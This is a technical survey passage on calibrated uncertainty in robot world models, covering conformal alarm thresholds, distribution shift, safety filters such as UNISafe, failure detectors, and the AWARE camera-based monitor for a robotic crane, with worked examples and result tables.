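Malik and colleagues correct such a model without retraining it. They pass held-out transitions through the model, record the values $F_t(y_t)$, and fit an increasing curve $R$ that maps each predicted probability to its observed frequency. The corrected distribution is $R(F_t)$. In the example, $R$ maps 0.9 to 0.74 and 0.995 to 0.9, so the corrected 90% quantile is the model's original 99.5% quantile. For observations with several components, they fit a separate curve to each.

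The paper applies this correction to the type of ensemble used in PETS, but carries uncertainty through the plan differently. On the half-cheetah, the corrected model reached nearly the best reward after about 180,000 steps, and the paper reports that it needed half as many samples as the previous leading method. In a supermarket ordering task, the correction reduced the combined waste and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793 units. The uncorrected model wasted little but ran out of stock too often.

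Later work shows that world models still vary widely in calibration. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trained video models for robot manipulation with proper scoring rules and found well-calibrated uncertainty on test videos from the Bridge robot dataset. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced the dynamics model of a published robotic world model and compared four models' errors with their predicted standard deviations. All four were overconfident, by one to four orders of magnitude. If the errors are Gaussian and the average error is ten times the predicted standard deviation, an interval of one predicted standard deviation on either side of the prediction contains the outcome about 6% of the time instead of 68%. The test used only four trajectories, so the exact factors are uncertain, but sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

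### Why the false-alarm bound works for any score

The conformal proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so the bound holds even for a badly calibrated model or a deterministic predictor that outputs no probabilities. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gets both a predicted standard deviation and a prediction error from the same world model, and sets a conformal threshold for each in the same way.

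Calibrated probabilities affect how many faults the monitor catches in each state. In the earlier robot example, normal noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the smooth floor and 1.0 on the gravel path, and the fault shifts the reading by 0.8. In the table, every method has a pooled false-alarm rate of 1%, and each reading counts as an independent draw.

| Score | Alarm on the floor above | Faults caught on the floor | Faults caught on gravel |
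|---|---|---|---|
| Raw residual | 2.33 | practically none | 6.4% |
| Residual divided by the correct spread | 0.26 | practically all | 3.8% |
| Divided by a spread ten times too small on both surfaces | 0.26 | practically all | 3.8% |
| Divided by a spread five times too large on the floor only | 1.16 | practically none | 6.4% |
| Raw residual with a separate threshold for each surface | 0.26 | practically all | 3.8% |

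If a model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, detection does not suffer, because calibration raises the threshold by that factor too. Errors that differ between states do matter, and a reliability curve over all the data can miss them. For example, a model that ignored the surface and always predicted the same mixture of the two noise distributions would be perfectly calibrated overall, but no better than the raw residual at finding the fault. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly warns that good calibration on average does not ensure good calibration in rare, safety-critical situations.

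The correction by Malik and colleagues has the same limit. It applies one increasing curve to all states, so it cannot shrink the spread on the floor without also shrinking it on gravel. If that curve is symmetric and the score measures how far out in the predicted distribution a reading lies, the correction leaves the ranking of steps unchanged, so the conformal threshold flags the same steps as before. Recalibration can still help a planner, which uses the probabilities to estimate rewards.

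The last row of the table shows that a deterministic predictor can match a probabilistic one if the engineers know which states differ and give each its own threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this as group-balanced conformal prediction. It bounds the false-alarm rate on each surface separately, but a 1% target requires at least 99 independent nominal examples from each surface, or 990 for ten surfaces. A probabilistic predictor learns the noise level from the observation and needs no list of surfaces, so it becomes more attractive as the number of distinct situations grows.

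### Why steps within an episode do not count separately

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Scores from the same episode violate this because the steps share conditions such as load and temperature, and each state depends on the previous one. If the floor is slippery during one episode, hundreds of consecutive scores may be high.

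A standard formula for clustered samples shows how much information this can cost. If $n$ episodes have $m$ steps each and any two steps in the same episode have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent steps is

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With five episodes of 1,000 steps and a correlation of only 0.1, the 5,000 steps are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. This equivalent number can't exceed $n/\rho$, which is also 50 here, however long the episodes are, so adding episodes helps much more than lengthening them.

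*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates its detector on scores from whole trajectories. Its guarantee bounds the chance of any false alarm during a new successful trajectory. This is also more useful to an operator than a per-step bound. At 20 steps a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per step means 3,600 false alarms an hour, while a rate of 5% per 1,000-step episode means about four episodes an hour contain a false alarm.

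Ward and colleagues also use one score per trajectory, the maximum after smoothing over a 50-step window. Their claim of a guaranteed rate is slightly too strong, because they average thresholds from 32 random splits of the calibration data, and the standard proof covers the threshold from a single split. In their tests on a simulated pushing task, the predicted uncertainty was generally higher when they recoloured the block or reduced its friction.

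*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes the maximum as simple but conservative. If the normal score always peaks when the robot grips an object, that peak sets the threshold for the whole episode, and smaller faults at other times go unnoticed. The alternative is a threshold that varies over time. The engineers use some of the calibration episodes to compute the average score at each step and the others to measure the largest deviation from that average. The minimum of 19 episodes for a 5% target then applies only to the second group. Mittag and colleagues likewise calibrate each score against clean scores from the same time step.

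### When the policy or the environment changes

A new policy can invalidate the threshold even if the world model and the physics stay the same, because the robot visits different states and chooses different actions. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect on 192 transitions from 15 episodes of a real Franka robot arm. Their world model predicts image features, and the score is the plain prediction error. They drew calibration data mostly from small movements and test data mostly from large ones, which the model predicts less well.

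| Strength of the shift | Normal outcomes accepted, ordinary threshold | Normal outcomes accepted, reweighted threshold | Effective calibration size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The target was 90%, so under the strongest shift a monitor with the ordinary threshold would raise false alarms on 45% of steps instead of 10%. The reweighted threshold corrects this by weighting calibration steps more heavily if they are more likely under the new policy. Suppose 90% of the calibration steps are slow movements and 10% are fast, while the new policy uses both equally often. Each slow step gets a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx 0.56$ and each fast step a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. The drawback is that a few fast steps largely determine the threshold, and 100 calibration steps are equivalent to only about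 36 equally weighted ones.

In practice, engineers have to estimate the weights. Mittal and Gupta trained a classifier to distinguish old from new inputs, which requires no outcomes from the new policy. Capping the weights at 5 increased the effective size of the calibration set, but the share of accepted outcomes under the strongest shift fell to 83.8%. The test was favourable because the researchers created the shift through a single known quantity, the size of the movement, and resampled the same 192 transitions for calibration and testing. If a policy enters states missing from the calibration data, there are no examples of those states to reweight.

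The calibration of the model's probabilities also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues define calibration over the states and actions that occur under the current policy, so a reliability curve measured under one policy may not apply to another.

Reweighting assumes that the environment still responds to each action as before. If that changes, the bound on false alarms no longer applies. When a motor jams, the resulting alarms are correct, but a harmless change, such as new lighting or a different floor, can also raise the scores and push false alarms far above the chosen rate. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) gives the example of a car on ice, which the method can account for only if the car drove over some ice during calibration. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets its thresholds on tasks that the robot has practised and applies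 them to new ones, where it says the assumption holds only approximately.

Engineers can keep the threshold up to date by recalculating it from recent episodes. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a rolling window and weights that decay with age, both of which limit how much the guarantee weakens when conditions change slowly. But wear in a joint is also a slow change, so a window that adapts to the seasons may adapt to the wear too, and the threshold then rises as the fault grows. An engineer could see how far the threshold has moved by comparing it with a fixed reference, such as episodes recorded when the robot was known to be healthy.

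## Warning before the agent acts: model disagreement in safety filters

A monitor based on residuals raises its alarm only after the robot has acted, which is too late if the action knocks over a tower of blocks. Ensemble disagreement can be computed before the robot acts, so a program called a safety filter can use it to check a proposed action and replace it if necessary. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) add disagreement to a filter based on Dreamer's world model. They tested their filter, UNISafe, in simulation and on a real robot arm that plays Jenga.

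A safety filter that doesn't measure the world model's uncertainty can approve dangerous actions when the model predicts a harmless outcome. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that must avoid a region missing from the training data. When the world model simulates driving into that region, the predicted car jumps back to a safe place. The predicted state resembles the training data, so the filter has to evaluate the transition that led to it, not just the state itself.

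### Measuring disagreement in latent space

Seo and colleagues train the world model on a fixed set of recordings and then freeze it. They then train a separate ensemble on the resulting latent states, with ten networks for the car and five for the robot arm. Each network takes a latent state and an action and outputs a Gaussian over the next latent state. Training the ensemble and the world model together would be unstable because the latent states keep changing while the world model learns.

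The simplest measure of disagreement, the variance of the networks' means, ignores how much noise each network predicts. UNISafe instead uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which compares whole distributions. If $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the disagreement is

$$u=H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k)$$

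The first term is the total uncertainty of the combined prediction, and the second is the average noise that the networks predict. The difference is the epistemic part. With the quadratic Rényi entropy, $H(p)=-\ln\int p(z)^2\,dz$, this has an exact formula for Gaussians, so the filter does not need to draw samples. For two networks that predict the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the formula simplifies to

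$$u=\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}}$$

Suppose the two means are 0.9 and 1.1.

| Predicted standard deviation | Variance of the means | Jensen–Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The same gap between two networks' mean predictions is a serious disagreement if both predict almost no noise, but a trivial one if they predict a lot. A deterministic ensemble cannot adjust for predicted noise. The divergence also has a maximum of $\ln K$ for $K$ networks, or about 1.6 for five. Once the predictions no longer overlap, moving them further apart hardly changes it. The latent state in the robot tasks has 1,536 components, so small differences in many of them are enough to eliminate the overlap.

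Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories. For Jenga, they used 30 trajectories, found the level of disagreement that 10% of the steps in each one exceeded, and took the 28th smallest of these 30 values as the threshold. If new trajectories come from the same distribution, at least 90% of them should have no more than 10% of their steps above the threshold. Using each trajectory's highest value would have given a stricter guarantee, but a few noisy estimates would have raised the threshold so far that the filter missed unfamiliar transitions. As with the other conformal thresholds, the guarantee covers false alarms, not the share of dangerous actions caught.

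### States from which failure is unavoidable

A warning about the next action may still come too late to prevent an accident. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds the states from which no sequence of actions can avoid failure. It starts from a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative in failure states, such as a collapsed tower, and computes a value for every state:

$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\right\}$$

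Here $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. The value is the smallest margin the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A state gets a negative value if it is a failure or if every action leads to a state with a negative value, so the analysis works backwards from failures to the last point where the robot could still have avoided them.

The simulated car drives at 1 m/s and can turn by at most 1.25 radians a second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 m. In one test, the forbidden zones begin 0.6 m on either side of a centre line. A car heading for a boundary at an angle $\theta$ must start turning at least $0.8\,(1-\cos\theta)$ metres away to avoid crossing it, which is 0.11 m at 30 degrees, 0.4 m at 60 degrees and 0.8 m at 90 degrees. A car on the centre line that points straight at a boundary is therefore certain to cross it, even though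 it is 0.6 m away.

UNISafe treats unfamiliar transitions as a second kind of failure by replacing the margin with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\right\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The reachability analysis then also gives a negative value to familiar states from which the robot cannot avoid unfamiliar ones.

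It is impossible to compute $V$ exactly for a latent state with hundreds of components. Seo and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning on sequences imagined by the world model, which also yields a fallback policy that seeks the safest action. The robot does not have to practise near accidents. During operation, the filter performs these checks at every step:

1. The task policy, or a human operator, proposes an action.
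2. If the ensemble's disagreement about this action is above $\epsilon$, or the value of the predicted next state is at or below a small safety margin, the filter replaces the action with the fallback policy's action.
3. If disagreement about the fallback action is also above $\epsilon$, the robot halts and a human has to take over.

In one Jenga test, the researchers changed the colour of the target block. Model disagreement stayed below the threshold, and the filter kept correcting unsafe actions. When the scene looked very different from the training data, disagreement about the fallback action was too high and the robot halted.

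### Results with and without uncertainty

The main comparison is with LatentSafe, an earlier filter that applies the same reachability analysis only to known failures. In one set of car tests, the training data contained 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided the danger zone and between 0 and 1,000 random ones, some of which entered it. The table shows each filter's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that it classifies correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

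| Random trajectories | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

UNISafe did as well with 10 random trajectories as with 100, while LatentSafe needed several hundred to match it. On a real robot, some of these trajectories would be accidents, so needing fewer of them is a considerable advantage. Once the data covered the danger zone well, the uncertainty estimate did not help further. Even with 50 random trajectories, the two filters performed about equally well overall, with UNISafe keeping the car safe from 97% of roughly 10,000 safe starting states and LatentSafe from 98%. UNISafe did better in 181 difficult cases where the car started out facing the danger zone, keeping it safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for LatentSafe.

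In a test with no failures in the training data, UNISafe classified 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this share to 56%.

The second simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data consisted of 3,000 successful and failed trajectories from a DreamerV3 agent, and the researchers tested each filter on that agent from 1,000 random starting positions. They also replaced UNISafe's measure of uncertainty with others, including disagreement within a deterministic ensemble, whose networks predict only a mean.

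| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Disagreement of a deterministic ensemble | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Largest variance predicted by any network | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The deterministic ensemble prevented failures at least as well as the probabilistic one, though the difference of two percentage points is only about one standard error with 1,000 runs. However, the deterministic ensemble replaced half of all actions and left 28% of runs unfinished, so here the probabilistic output mainly reduced unnecessary interventions. Even UNISafe replaced more than a third of the agent's actions, five times as many as LatentSafe.

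For the Jenga experiments, Seo and colleagues collected 720 trajectories on the real arm: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe, even though the researchers had given LatentSafe a larger safety margin so that it would intervene more readily. The difference is far too large to be chance. However, the recorded actions do not change in response to the filter's corrections, and because all the sequences had originally ended in collapse, the test does not show how often UNISafe would interrupt harmless play.

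These results are compatible with those of PEDM, whose variance alone was close to chance at detecting faults on two of four tasks, because the two methods had to detect different things. PEDM had to detect that the environment had changed, which need not make the input unfamiliar, while UNISafe has to detect that a proposed action would lead outside the recorded experience. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances occur, so the filter does not replace a monitor that checks what actually happened. They also point out that the world model can be wrong about familiar transitions, and that they cannot guarantee the safety of the whole system.

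### A novelty penalty instead of a veto

Engineers can also discourage unfamiliar actions without forbidding them. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, do this with a deterministic world model and a separate novelty detector. The world model predicts image features, and the detector is a variational autoencoder trained on the same images. As with the CVAE of Prashant and colleagues, a large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar input. A planner generates many action sequences and prefers those with the lowest cost:

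$$L=L_g+w\sum_i L_r(z_i)$$

The first term, $L_g$, is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal. The second is the sum of the reconstruction errors of all predicted states, weighted by $w$.

Jing and Boularias tested the planner on simulated tasks with loose particles, a rope and a cloth. They deliberately used small training sets of random actions, with 2,000 images for the particles, 20,000 for the rope and 500 for the cloth. The table shows how much the penalty changed the average final distance from the goal, compared with planning without it. Negative values are improvements.

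| Weight of the novelty penalty | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

With the best weight for each task, the penalty reduced the distance by 7%, 27% and 42%. These figures are probably too favourable, because each is an average over only five scenes and the best weight comes from the same test. But the rope and cloth results improved at every weight, so the penalty probably does help on those tasks. If the weight is too large, the penalty may count for too much against the goal when the planner selects actions.

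The detector checks only the predicted state, so it would probably miss the car that jumps back to a familiar place. Seo and colleagues tested a different detector that has the same limitation because it estimates how likely a latent state is without using the action. Its balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.94 for UNISafe.

A penalty also lets the planner accept an unfamiliar route if it leads close enough to the goal. With a penalty weight of 0.25, a plan with a goal distance of 1.0 and a total reconstruction error of 4.0 scores 2.0. A familiar plan with a goal distance of 2.1 and a total error of 0.4 scores 2.2, so the planner picks the unfamiliar one, which has the lower score. This may be harmless when pushing a rope. On the block task, Seo and colleagues trained a policy from recordings with a penalty for uncertainty, and it still failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe lowered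 the failure rate to 26%, but a third of the runs remained unfinished.

### Confidence and conformity

An uncertainty estimate describes the model's confidence before the outcome is known. A residual or a likelihood measures conformity, which is how well the observed outcome fits the model. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure detector should use conformity, because a model can be confident while the execution goes wrong.

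Their world model learns to transform random Gaussian noise into the latent state four steps ahead, given the preceding images and the robot's commands. To score a real observation, they run the transformation backwards and measure the squared length of the resulting noise vector. The latent state has 2,048 components, so if the model were perfect, the scores of normal observations would average 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64. An observation that is unlikely under the model should map to a much longer vector.

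Huang and colleagues compared three scores from this model: conformity, the error of a single prediction, and the spread of 16 sampled predictions. They used four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle or pulling back tissue, two in simulation and two on a real surgical robot. The test set had 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones, covering 20 types of failure. For each task and score, the alarm threshold was the highest value in 19 other successful runs. The table shows the results for the camera on the robot's wrist. The last column uses thresholds chosen afterwards so that at most 5% of successful runs in each task raised an alarm.

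| Score | Failures detected | False alarms | Failures detected with at most 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 95.6% | 2.5% | 96.9% |
| Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% | 29.1% |
| Spread of the predictions | 4.1% | 0% | 6.9% |

Alarms raised at random in 5% of runs would also catch about 5% of failures, so the spread was almost useless. The conformity score detected 93.4% of failures in the wrist view, with 4.7% false alarms, averaged over four training runs with different random seeds. With a fixed camera it detected only 46% of failures, but it still did much better than the other two.

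The conformity score can also miss an abnormality that is already present in the preceding images, because the model may predict that it will continue, and the observation then fits the prediction. This may explain why, with the fixed camera, the score detected only 3 of the 20 runs in which the needle started in an unusual place.

Huang and colleagues adapted the spread score from Ward and colleagues, whose own test had produced the opposite ranking. Ward and colleagues tested a two-armed robot that plugged in cables in a data centre and whose most common failure was dropping the cable. Their world model learned from 83 normal runs. Its predicted uncertainty classified 92.0% of runs correctly, compared with 87.9% for its prediction error. They suggest that the error is less informative than the predicted spread because a prediction can match the outcome by chance even in an abnormal situation.

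The test had only 7 normal and 9 failed runs, so the difference between the two scores amounts to less than one run and is weak evidence for either score. One recorded failure is more interesting. The robot began to unplug a cable that was already in place, and the uncertainty rose sharply before the grippers dropped the cable. The uncertainty also rose during three abandoned attempts to grasp a cable, which were harmless but rare in the training data.

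The two tests probably gave different results partly because they involved different kinds of failure. A robot that unplugs the wrong cable is doing something absent from the training data, so the model's input is unfamiliar. Many of the surgical failures began with familiar images and commands. When the researchers made the needle slip out of the gripper, the spread detected none of the 20 cases in the wrist view, while conformity detected all of them. Of the 13 failures that the spread detected in that view, 6 involved an unusual starting position.

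Unfamiliar images did not always widen the spread of predictions. Of the 40 runs with simulated blood on the lens, the spread detected 1 and conformity detected all 40. Huang and colleagues measured the spread of samples from a single model. Unlike ensemble disagreement, this spread may stay narrow on unfamiliar input. Their result is strong evidence against using this kind of spread to detect failures, but they did not test the kind of uncertainty that UNISafe uses. The closest comparison in their paper is disagreement among three copies of the robot's policy, which detected 32% of failures.

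The result does not favour deterministic predictors either. Conformity, which uses the whole predicted distribution, detected almost five times as many failures as the error of a single prediction from the same model. But it can be computed only after the observation four steps later, so a safety filter cannot use it to reject an action in advance. On average, the wrist-view alarm came 0.98 seconds after a failure began. A robot can use disagreement to check each proposed action and conformity to check its result.

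### Reading failure from a frozen world model

Confidence and conformity don't measure failure directly, so they can miss a robot that stalls in a familiar position while every prediction comes true. *FARM* therefore learns from labelled successes and failures. Its detector compresses the internal state of a frozen world model to 32 numbers and has only 33,985 adjustable parameters, so most of the information needed to detect failure must already be in that state.

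The main training set contains 178 successful and 172 failed simulated runs of seven tasks. On held-out runs of these tasks, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.86. It also gave some early warning, with an AUROC of 0.75 after a quarter of the task's time. Each label applies to a whole run, so the detector learns to give high scores even to early steps of a failed run, before anything has visibly gone wrong.

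The need for labelled failures limits the method most on new tasks. In a separate comparison with 210 training runs, *FARM*'s AUROC fell from 0.84 on the training tasks to 0.66 on three others. A simple check of whether the policy's successive action plans agree, which needs no failure labels, reached 0.68. After further training on 35 labelled runs of each new task, *FARM*'s AUROC rose to 0.76. To obtain such data, engineers would have to let the robot fail repeatedly or collect failures that happen anyway.

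### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Many of the policies in these experiments learned by imitation, which means that they copy recorded demonstrations instead of seeking reward.

| Work | What controlled the robot | How it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues, block task | DreamerV3 agent and the policy with an uncertainty penalty | reinforcement learning |
| Seo and colleagues, block task | diffusion policy | imitation of 200 safe trajectories |
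| Seo and colleagues, Jenga | human operator or replayed actions | no learned policy |
| Jing and Boularias | planner | no learned policy |
| Huang and colleagues | action-chunking transformer | imitation |
| Ward and colleagues, cables | human operator | no learned policy |
| Ward and colleagues, simulated pushing | diffusion policy | imitation |
| *FARM*, SO-101 robot arm | policy developed by the researchers | reinforcement learning |

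UNISafe is the only one of these methods tested on both kinds of policy in the same task. The tests also included a harder version of the task, with blocks of varying size, weight and friction.

| Policy and version | Failures without a filter | With LatentSafe | With UNISafe | Unfinished with UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, normal | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation, normal | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
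| Reinforcement learning, hard | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, hard | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

LatentSafe made the imitation policy fail more often. The filters' training data came from the reinforcement learning agent, so the imitation policy probably led the robot into states that this data covered less well, where LatentSafe overestimated the safety of its corrections. UNISafe reduced failures for both policies but left many more of the imitation policy's runs unfinished.

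There is less evidence from reinforcement learning for failure readouts. *FARM* includes 70 runs of the SO-101 policy. Without labelled runs from that robot, the detector's AUROC was 0.58, or 0.70 when trained on a larger set of simulated runs. Training on labelled runs from the robot raised it to 0.83. These scores use only the last 0.7 seconds of each recording, so they measure how well the detector recognises a failure, not how early it can warn of one. Huang and colleagues compared confidence and conformity only on imitation policies, so the comparison still needs repeating on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

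## Noisy cameras and simulated training data: a robotic crane, 2026

Most of the monitors described so far received clean numbers from a simulator or from a robot's own sensors. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, by Luke Beddow and colleagues at Imperial College London, describes a monitor that can watch a real robotic crane through cameras alone. A person, not a reinforcement learning agent, steers the crane with a joystick, and the monitor treats the joystick commands as the actions. As in the earlier cases, the world model predicts the next state from past states and actions. The crane is a useful test because the sensor noise is real and the world model learned only from simulated experience.

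### The crane and the recordings

Three motors turn the crane, raise its boom and wind its cable. The payload hangs freely, so it can swing from the boom and tilt at the end of the cable. Five operators moved it through random waypoints in 240 recorded runs, of which 80 were normal. In 40 runs, the payload or cable was knocked once. In the other 120, one motor ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed.

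Beddow and colleagues measured every run in two ways. The low-noise version combines motion capture of the payload with data from the crane's own motor encoders and the exact joystick position. The high-noise version uses only four cameras, two of which track the operator's hands to work out the commands. It represents conditions at ports and power plants where old machines lack sensors or security rules forbid connecting to them.

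The monitor had to raise no alarms in a normal run and at least one alarm during the fault in a faulty run. The main measure is average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold falls and the monitor finds more faults. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a random signal scored 0.17 in this test.

Precision depends on how common faults are, and two thirds of these runs were faulty. If a monitor caught 80% of faulty runs and raised a false alarm in 10% of normal ones, 94% of its alarms here would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 were faulty, less than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

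### What dividing by the predicted spread gains and hides

The world model outputs a Gaussian for each component of the next state, with mean $\hat s$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. It learns by minimising the negative log-likelihood. For each component, the monitor divides the residual by the predicted standard deviation and averages the result over $N=20$ steps, or one second:

$$e_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t-N}^{t-1}\frac{|s_{k+1}-\hat s_{k+1}|}{\hat\sigma_{k+1}}$$

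It then measures how far this error is from its average in ten normal reference runs, in units of its normal scatter. If the model is calibrated and the noise is independent from step to step, the scaled error averages 0.80 in normal operation, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

Suppose the measured swing angle differs from the prediction by 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees, for a whole second.

| Predicted standard deviation | Scaled error | Distance from normal |
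|---|---|---|
| 0.02 radians | 3.0 | 16 |
| 0.10 radians | 0.6 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 3, the monitor raises an alarm only in the first case. If the cameras do misread the angle by about 0.1 radians, dividing by the predicted spread has prevented a false alarm. But the network may have predicted a wide spread because the movement was hard to learn, as Seitzer and colleagues found at physical contacts. The division would then hide a real push on the payload. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026), which reviews the problems of networks that predict both a mean and a variance, generally found no such training difficulties in its own experiments, so they may depend on the network and the data.

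As with a conformal threshold, an error in the predicted spread that is the same everywhere does no harm, because it affects the reference runs too. Dividing by the spread therefore helps only if the network correctly predicts which moments are noisier than others.

On the crane, when AWARE's recurrent version used only its prediction error, the division raised average precision slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90 with motion capture and from 0.55 to 0.59 with cameras. The network was trained to predict a distribution whether or not the error was divided, so the comparison does not show how a deterministic network would have done.

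Ward and colleagues instead use the predicted spread itself as an alarm score, so a wider spread raises their score but lowers AWARE's. Their approach suits a network whose spread grows on unfamiliar input, while AWARE's suits one whose spread follows sensor noise. A single Gaussian network gives no way to tell whether unfamiliar input or sensor noise widened its prediction.

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) offers a third option. Its detector uses a Kalman filter, a classical method for tracking a system through noisy measurements. For a single measurement, the detector divides the squared residual by the predicted variance, which gives 9 and 0.36 for the two cases in the table. This ratio should exceed 3.84 in only 5% of normal steps. If the filter becomes too uncertain about the system's state, the detector stops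 declaring new faults and marks the data as temporarily uninformative. The crane's indicator lamp shows green for normal operation and red for an alert. A monitor that used only the ratio would leave the lamp green when uncertainty was high, even though it could no longer distinguish normal operation from a fault.

### Estimating the strength of the motors

AWARE's second signal is an estimate of seven hidden properties of the crane: the strength and rotor inertia of each motor, and the mass of the payload. These values are known in simulation, where a teacher network turns them into a latent code that the world model receives as an extra input. A student network learns to produce the same code from the last 64 steps (3.2 seconds) of states and actions. Only the student is available on the real crane, and the monitor raises an alarm if the student's code moves too far from its codes in the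 reference runs.

The design comes from robot control. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes a four-legged robot that walked on outdoor terrain without real-world training data. Its controller estimated such a code from recent movements. Unlike a controller, a monitor should not adapt to a weak motor. Suppose a command should turn the crane by 0.010 radians in one step, but a motor at half strength turns it by only 0.005. A world model that received the current code would predict about 0.005, and the residual would be close to zero. Beddow and colleagues therefore give the world model the typical code from the reference runs. When they used the current code instead, the average precision of the prediction error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with motion capture and from 0.59 to 0.50 with cameras.

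Another network decodes the latent code into physical values, which helps locate the fault. It identified the weakened motor in 93% of cases with motion capture and 88% with cameras. Its estimate of the motor's strength was rough, off by an average of 17 percentage points with motion capture and 18 with cameras. The estimate takes about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle after a fault begins.

### Why the predicted spread did not solve the noise problem

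The next table gives the average precision for each signal alone and for both together. The plain models use the same types of network as AWARE but have no estimate of the dynamics. The strongest baseline is Robotic World Model (RWM), a recurrent network from *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025). It also predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and for this comparison it estimated the crane's hidden properties directly.

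| Model | Motion capture: prediction error | Motion capture: dynamics | Motion capture: both | Cameras: prediction error | Cameras: dynamics | Cameras: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated simulator | 0.77 | – | – | 0.45 | – | – |
| Plain recurrent model | 0.86 | – | – | 0.53 | – | – |
| Plain Transformer | 0.84 | – | – | 0.41 | – | – |
| RWM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
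| AWARE, recurrent | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| AWARE, Transformer | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

With motion capture, the plain recurrent model scores 0.86, not far below the best result of 0.93. With cameras, its score drops to 0.53, while AWARE with a Transformer still scores 0.77. The paper's claim of a 26% improvement over RWM is relative. The absolute improvement is 0.16, from 0.61 to 0.77.

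As on the gravel path, a small fault cannot be detected in large noise, even when the predicted spread is correct. Suppose a fault shifts the swing angle by 0.025 radians. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 radians, the average scaled error over one second increases from 0.80 to 1.35, a rise of about four times its normal scatter. If the standard deviation is 0.10 radians, the average increases only to 0.82, a rise of less than a fifth of its normal scatter. Dividing the error by the spread controls the false-alarm rate in both cases, but the fault is detectable only in the first. Taking absolute values before averaging makes a small, steady shift even harder to detect, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel.

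Noise also enters the calculation in several places. It corrupts the history from which the model predicts as well as the observation that the monitor compares with the prediction. The camera system calculates velocities from successive positions, which amplifies errors. With independent position errors of 0.01 radians and 0.05 seconds between readings, the velocity error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.01}{0.05}\approx 0.28\text{ radians per second}$$

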